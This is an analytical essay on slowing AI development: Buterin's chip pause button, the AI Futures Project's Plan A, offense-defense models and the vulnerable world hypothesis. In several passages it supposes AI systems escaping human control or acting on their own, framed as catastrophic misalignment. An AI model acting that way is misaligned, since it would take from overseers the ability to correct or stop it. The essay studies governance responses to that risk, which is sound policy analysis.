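The AI Futures Project published a detailed alternative to racing in July 2026. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan, which has more than a dozen supplements, describes year by year through 2040 what would happen if the United States made only good choices while other countries behaved as they normally would, including by trying to thwart America when that served their interests. Alexander calls it a wish list and hopes voters will use it as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals.

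The plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI together. In the story, several alarming new models convince the US government that it has lost control of events. It still won't slow down alone because it expects China to keep going. A joint agreement removes that reason for racing.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules for hardware. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centers that house them would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell, and data centers would have to be very secure against hacking. Eventually, the chips in data centers would carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States stop them from running at any time.

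Plan A's switch is close to Buterin's pause button, but his design gives a veto to three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, while Plan A gives it to the two governments with the most powerful militaries in the race. Countries on neither side would not control the switch that could pause their own data centers. This arrangement might prevent a catastrophe, but it would be hard to describe as spreading power widely.

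The second difference is what happens when someone uses the switch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post about the plan, describes a scenario in which one country thinks another is doing something unsafe and shuts down the other country's most valuable investments, and the other country retaliates in the same way. The post criticizes the plan for not explaining how the two would settle a dispute before that point, and suggests the plan might amount to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. Governments would see this risk in advance and might refuse to sign.

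The post's word for the result, "obliteration", is too strong for a brief stop, because the chips survive. A long stop would still be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, and at that rate a chip that sits idle for a year loses about a third of its value.

Under Buterin's weekly signatures, a body that wanted to punish China would have to turn off American data centers too. This makes the switch less useful as a threat between rivals, though a country with few data centers would still lose little if it were used. Two governments in a dispute also could not escalate one step at a time, since the first refusal to sign would stop everyone.

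In November the AI Futures Project also proposed a more modest step, reallocating compute starting in January 2027. It estimated this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year, but thought a year would most likely not be enough.

Buterin and the AI Futures Project can agree on the length of a delay and still assess it very differently. Buterin considers whether slower growth leaves the world better off, and an extra year of work on defenses can easily meet that standard. The AI Futures Project considers whether the delay is long enough to make superintelligence safe. A government that accepted Buterin's argument and slowed construction could do some good and still lose control of AI.

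### A movement or one author

By late 2026, many people wanted AI or its infrastructure to grow more slowly, but most had not reached that view through d/acc. Sanders wanted a moratorium, MacCarthy and Klaus thought slower building would be good business, the AI Futures Project worried about losing control of AI, and some voters did not want a data center nearby.

The people most closely associated with d/acc had mostly set out their views before Buterin changed his. In 2023 Nielsen approved of giving up ozone-damaging chemicals, which shows sympathy for restraint in principle but isn't a position on limiting compute. The economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined a panel at Ethereum's 2024 conference, about two months before Buterin described the pause button. Their presence shows that d/acc interested people outside AI safety, but not whether they would accept a pause or a cap.

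A startup incubator such as Entrepreneur First, which has a program for d/acc founders, can help someone develop an air filter or a tool for finding software bugs, but it has no obvious way to slow a competitor's data center. People can therefore spend years building d/acc technology without deciding whether they support slowing AI. Buterin's essays cover both subjects, so when he changes his mind about slowing AI, d/acc can seem to have changed even if the builders' views have not.

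A small company that makes AI tools for defense would have reason to resist slower data-center growth. It rents the same kinds of chips as everyone else, and if construction slows while demand keeps rising, it could lose out to richer customers. Stocktwits reports that Buterin, in his earlier reply to Sanders, warned that limits on very large sites could hurt smaller, decentralized data centers. Who gets the remaining chips may determine whether slower growth spreads power or concentrates it.

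## What the fallback concedes about a defensive equilibrium

Critics of d/acc can take Buterin's pause button, and his later support for slower data-center growth, as an admission that defense cannot win. How much he has admitted depends on why he needs a fallback. There are three plausible readings:

- Insurance: defenses will probably be good enough, but they might fail, so it is sensible to keep a backup.
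- Timing: a defensive equilibrium exists, but dangerous AI may arrive before people have built the defenses.
- Structural: the world can stay safe only while somebody controls access to large amounts of compute, so widely held defenses are not enough.

Under the insurance reading, the fallback implies only that defenses have some chance of failing. Under the timing reading, the world may not reach a defensive equilibrium in time. Under the structural reading, such an equilibrium may not exist, because a world that depends on a central gate doesn't meet the definition of one.

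### A backup as insurance

Someone can want the option to pause and still be quite confident in defense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, that defenses have a 10% chance of failing, and that a pause would prevent the catastrophe in 30% of the cases where they fail. The option to pause is then worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 30 units. If the locks and inspections cost 5 units, they are worth buying unless the chance that defenses fail is below about 1.7%.

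The result changes if the switch could itself cause a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to seize power, with the same loss of 1,000 units, the total expected loss from having the switch is 15 units. The switch is then justified only if the defenses have more than a 5% chance of failing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe offers neither useful past cases nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, moving the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1% cuts the value of the option from 30 units to 0.3. That is a fair objection to anyone who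 claims to have calculated the answer, but someone who declines the insurance is also relying on an estimate that the chance of failure is small.

Insurance describes Buterin's January 2025 position well, because he would have used the pause only after warning signs. It describes his November 2026 position less well, because by then he wanted slower construction without waiting for an emergency. One of his reasons was that people need more time to protect themselves, which is the timing reading.

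### A model of the timing reading

Suppose AI makes a catastrophic attack easy at date *A*, and adequate defenses are in place at date *D*. If *A* comes before *D*, the world is exposed to such an attack for *D* − *A* years.

A pause of *p* years delays the dangerous capability by *p* years. It also delays the defenses, because defenders use AI too. If the pause delays defenses by a fraction *s* of its length, or *s* × *p* years, the exposed period shrinks by *p*(1 − *s*) years.

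For example, if the gap is three years, the pause lasts two years and *s* = 0.3, defenders gain 2 × 0.7, or 1.4 years, which leaves the world exposed for 1.6 years. Even defenders who lost no time would gain only two years. To close the gap with *s* at 0.3, the pause would have to last about 4.3 years, or the original gap would have to be 1.4 years or less. The table shows how long a pause must last to close gaps of different lengths.

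| Gap without a pause | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 2.9 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 30 years |

If defenders work at 70% of their normal speed during a pause, then *s*, the share of speed they lose, is 0.3. The gain is the amount of defensive work they finish during the pause, measured in years at their normal speed. If they build nothing, the gain is zero however long the pause lasts.

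The value of *s* will differ between fields. A crew that installs air filters hardly needs AI, so its *s* is close to 0. A programmer who finds bugs with the best available model might lose nearly the whole pause. *s* can also be negative if the pause makes people work faster than usual. Buterin's remark that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency implies that *s* would be hugely negative.

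Closing a three-year gap in two years requires working only 1.5 times as fast as normal. Scientists developed the first COVID vaccine more than four times as fast as the previous record, although newer methods explain part of that. They were also working while people were dying, and a pause that begins with a warning, before any disaster, might not inspire the same effort.

The model favors the pause by assuming that it delays the dangerous capability by the full *p* years. If companies store chips during the pause and switch them on afterwards, a capability that was two years away may arrive on time. Defenders would then have lost 0.6 years with no benefit. The same happens if one country pauses and another attacks. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the West must not slow its own defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work.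 This is a strong argument against a one-sided pause, and it supports Buterin's demand for limits that bind every country equally.

The model is also too harsh, because it counts a pause as a failure unless it closes the gap completely. If each exposed year carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, cutting the exposure from three years to 1.6 lowers the total risk from 49% to 30%. Bostrom (2019) makes a similar point about the order of inventions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Where protection can't come first, he wants the gap to be short, so that other countermeasures "(or luck)" can get people through it.

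### When no pause is long enough

If adequate defenses never arrive, there is no date *D*, and no finite pause can close the gap. A pause only delays the day the dangerous capability appears, and the world is exposed from then on.

A pause also fails if attackers pull steadily further ahead. Suppose a new generation of attacks appears every year, while each matching generation of defenses takes a year and a half. Defenses then lag by half a year in the first generation, one year in the second, and a year and a half in the third. A pause that gains 1.4 years covers the first two generations and fails at the third, and one that gains twice as much fails at the sixth.

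A pause can therefore help the world reach a defensive equilibrium, but it cannot make one exist or make it last if attackers keep gaining. If governments needed one pause after another, they would be relying on the pauses instead of the defenses.

The structural reading, that attackers will stay ahead of defenders, also counts against Buterin's pause, which he called a stopgap. If safety required permanent control over compute, somebody would eventually have to control laptops as well, and he deliberately left those out. Much of his argument therefore depends on whether attackers do stay ahead.

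### How the balance changes as both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their analysis is useful for thinking about AI, which lets both sides find more software flaws or run more drones. In two of their models, growth in investment helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

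In one model, a software program has ten flaws that nobody knows about, and an attacker and a defender each find *x* of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so the attacker can expect to have *x*(10 − *x*)/10 useful flaws. That number rises until each side finds five, then falls, reaching zero when the defender has found all ten.

In the other model, an army invades across a border with ten possible crossing points. No point has room for more than one unit of troops, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. The attacker easily finds a weak point when both armies are small, but no weak points are left when both are large.

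Missile defense behaves differently. Suppose each missile fired at a ship faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of destroying it, and every missile that gets through hits. Doubling both sides' missiles then doubles the number of hits. The table applies their formulas to all three cases.

| Units invested by each side | Invading troops that break through | Useful software flaws | Missiles that hit the ship |
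|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for the turn toward defense. First, full protection at any one point defeats an attack there. Second, a defender who invests enough can protect every point fully. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors without some of them interfering with others. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think swarms of defensive drones might meet it, since drones can hover and coordinate.

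This is the best theoretical support for the claim that a defensive equilibrium exists, at least in software. It requires a finite number of flaws, and the simple model assumes that nobody adds new ones. In practice, defenders have to find most of the flaws faster than programmers introduce more. Having tools similar to the attackers' would help defenders, since both sides would then find many of the same flaws.

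They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why Buterin likes clean air so much. Defenders can't saturate the points to protect if those are all the pathogens that someone could make, because nobody can prepare a vaccine for each one. They might manage it if the points are the rooms where people share air, because the number of rooms is large but finite and one filter works against many germs.

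In the software model, the effect of a pause depends on whom it slows down. When each side has found five flaws, the attacker has 2.5 useful ones. Pausing both sides there leaves the attacker with those 2.5, whereas letting both continue to ten would leave none. If the pause holds the attacker at five while the defender goes on to eight, the attacker has only one. So a pause that slows everyone equally may keep the world at the most dangerous point, where attackers have the most useful flaws.

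*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* casts doubt on the assumption that every step toward a defensive equilibrium helps. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then need expensive arms to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. If attack is very easy now, a partial improvement in defense could therefore make two rival states worse off before further improvement makes them better off. The model doesn't cover terrorists or a hostile AI.

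Another difficulty is that people face many attackers at once. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. One neighbor has a contagious biological weapon that it never dared to use because the disease would have spread back to its own people. The walls would now prevent that. The example is contrived, but it shows that better defense in one conflict can make attack easier in another. A defensive equilibrium has to hold against all likely attackers together, which is harder to establish than an advantage over any one of them.

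Historical death rates from conflict don't settle the matter either, though some people find it reassuring that they show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. Nuclear deterrence, for example, can keep deaths low even where offense has the advantage.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

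Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate, and people have varied motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population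 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

For example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 who could each destroy a city, and halving their number would help very little.

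Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

The hypothesis doesn't rule out a defensive equilibrium. Bostrom writes that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop affordable protection. That period is then like the gap in the timing model, and the hard part is surviving it. But if no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The structural reading is right where destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity, and Bostrom says that developing protective technologies first is not a solution by itself in that case.

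Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap, simple procedure with which an ordinary person could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Some recipes are dangerous only in certain conditions. A pathogen may be harmless where people are already immune, and a missile may be less dangerous if someone has already built an effective shield. A dominant recipe is extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have built. His examples are a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he finds implausible, and tiny machines that copy themselves, which worry him more. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the research that leads to it.

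For vulnerabilities that individuals could exploit, Bostrom considers extremely effective policing. In his most intensive version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, which uploads encrypted video and sound. AI looks for suspicious behavior, and officers can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom does not recommend building it. He says there are weighty arguments on both sides, and he does not judge the overall balance in the paper.

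In his January 2025 essay, Buterin quotes the freedom tag as an extreme case of central control for safety. He makes his usual objection that whoever holds that control may be the danger. He adds that people overlook milder forms of central control, such as biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of their vaccines and keep their methods closed.

Buterin's objection is a good reason to fear surveillance, but it isn't evidence that the world can do without surveillance. If someone could destroy a city with a battery and a sheet of glass, the dangers of a surveillance state would not make the bomb any harder to build. He still needs defenses that work, or a delay long enough to develop them.

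Bostrom points out that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, so the world would have to build its surveillance system beforehand, though it could leave the system mostly unused until it was needed. Buterin wants the pause button ready in advance for the same reason. His system is much less intrusive because it monitors nobody and doesn't affect laptops. That also means it can't stop an individual who already knows a recipe for ruin and could only delay the AI that might discover one.

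### The case that slowing AI is the real safeguard

People who think the fallback shows that slowing AI matters most can argue that it protects against a wider range of threats than specific defenses do. A filter stops germs and a software patch closes one flaw, but slower AI reduces the danger from attacks nobody has thought of yet. They can also argue that Buterin turns to a compute cut in the most dangerous situation he considers, which makes it seem odd to call defense the main plan.

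The possibility of dominant recipes for ruin, meaning ones that can't be defended against, strengthens this argument. Nielsen expects that people will eventually discover recipes for ruin under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. Even one dominant recipe would rule out a defensive equilibrium. If all of them can be defended against, people may still need more time to develop the defenses and reach that equilibrium.

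Proponents of d/acc reply that slowing AI cannot be enough, because a pause helps only as much as the defensive work people do during it. After two years of only waiting, the world would face the same attacks with the same weak defenses.

Advocates of slowing can answer that the time gained doesn't have to be spent on filters and software. If *D* is instead the date when researchers learn to make AI trustworthy, the formula is the same, and the time is useful even if defenses never hold. This is a good answer to the danger of AI that acts on its own, but a weaker one to misuse, because, as Nielsen says, a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm for a doomsday cult. Either the cult would have to be kept away from the system, which raises the problem of control again, or its victims would need defenses. So the d/acc reply shows that slowing AI is not sufficient, but it may still be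 necessary.

### The case for resilience without a switch

Narayanan and Kapoor think the world can cope with AI by becoming more resilient to harm. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that the internet survived waves of attacks without restrictions on computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested software automatically. For years, anyone has been able to download testing tools that are far better than unaided humans at finding flaws. Defenders did well with these tools partly because they had better access to the systems being tested.

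They apply the same reasoning to biology. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without restricting AI. Those measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Their sharpest criticism is that restrictions on who can have powerful AI depend on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat them, and the damage would be greater if people had neglected other defenses. The timing model can represent this neglect. If having a pause button leads governments to relax, and adequate defenses arrive two years later than they otherwise would, the delay is longer than the 1.4 years the button gained in the example.

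Restrictions can also hold back defense directly. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and much else. It is also one of the technologies d/acc relies on most.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They accept that some modest limits could give defenders more time. They also explain that governments have done so little because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas an order to a few AI companies needs only the executive branch. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because the evidence from 2026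 suggests that many defenses take years to install even after people agree on them.

They mainly argue that ordinary policymaking could get the world to adequate protection. They also take a different view of what it means for protection to last. Under the definition they adopt, resilience doesn't necessarily aim at an equilibrium, because a society can keep absorbing shocks and adapting without ever reaching a point where defense has won.

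Buterin could accept most of this program, including open models and defenses spread across society, but he would reply that some disasters leave nobody to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements resolved the question. Unlike the asteroid risk, the risk from AI could grow while researchers study it, because companies keep building more capable systems.

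Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. This is in effect a fallback too, but it doesn't include hardware controls. A lock built into new chips would take about five years to cover 99% of the world's compute, so a government that waited for the trajectory to change before requiring the lock would have to respond without it.

### The case that the switch is the greater danger

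Other critics fear the global switch more than the AI it would stop. Even Bostrom, who takes global governance seriously, warns that it could create a world order with a "single point of failure". A world government captured by a harmful ideology or special interest might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. The capture of a global institution might also leave no outsiders to help, as there would be if an attack overcame only one country's defenses.

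The three signing bodies would be much weaker than a world government, but their powers might grow. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that nuclear controls could last because bombs need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. AI has no equally stable material requirement, so maintaining the same level of safety means regulating more and more machines as methods improve. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would gain permanent powers over what people may build, publish and research.

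This argument mostly concerns whether a defensive equilibrium would last. Even if defenses work, the world might still end up under a central power because the institution that paused hardware while they were developed never gave up its authority. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unused surveillance system would make oppression more likely, and the same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of an unused power to pause hardware.

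The d/acc reply relies on the safeguards in Buterin's design, mainly that the bodies can't spare an ally or single out an enemy. The switch is also easier to remove than most institutions, because if factories stopped installing the lock, it would gradually disappear as owners replaced their old chips.

These safeguards are much better at preventing selective use than at preventing expansion. Buterin is probably right that in ordinary times the weekly check-in would be too unpopular for politicians to extend to laptops. But governments would be considering an extension after the switch had already been used once, while people were frightened. People accept far worse inconveniences in an emergency, so they might accept a weekly check-in.

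The danger also depends on how well the pause works. If people finish their defenses in time, the bodies have little reason to keep the machines off. In the example with a three-year gap, adequate defenses are still 1.6 years away when a two-year pause ends. The bodies would then face pressure to keep refusing to sign, and later to extend the pause to smaller machines as those became dangerous. Governments could prevent this by setting an end date in advance, but they would then have to let the machines restart even if the defenses weren't ready.
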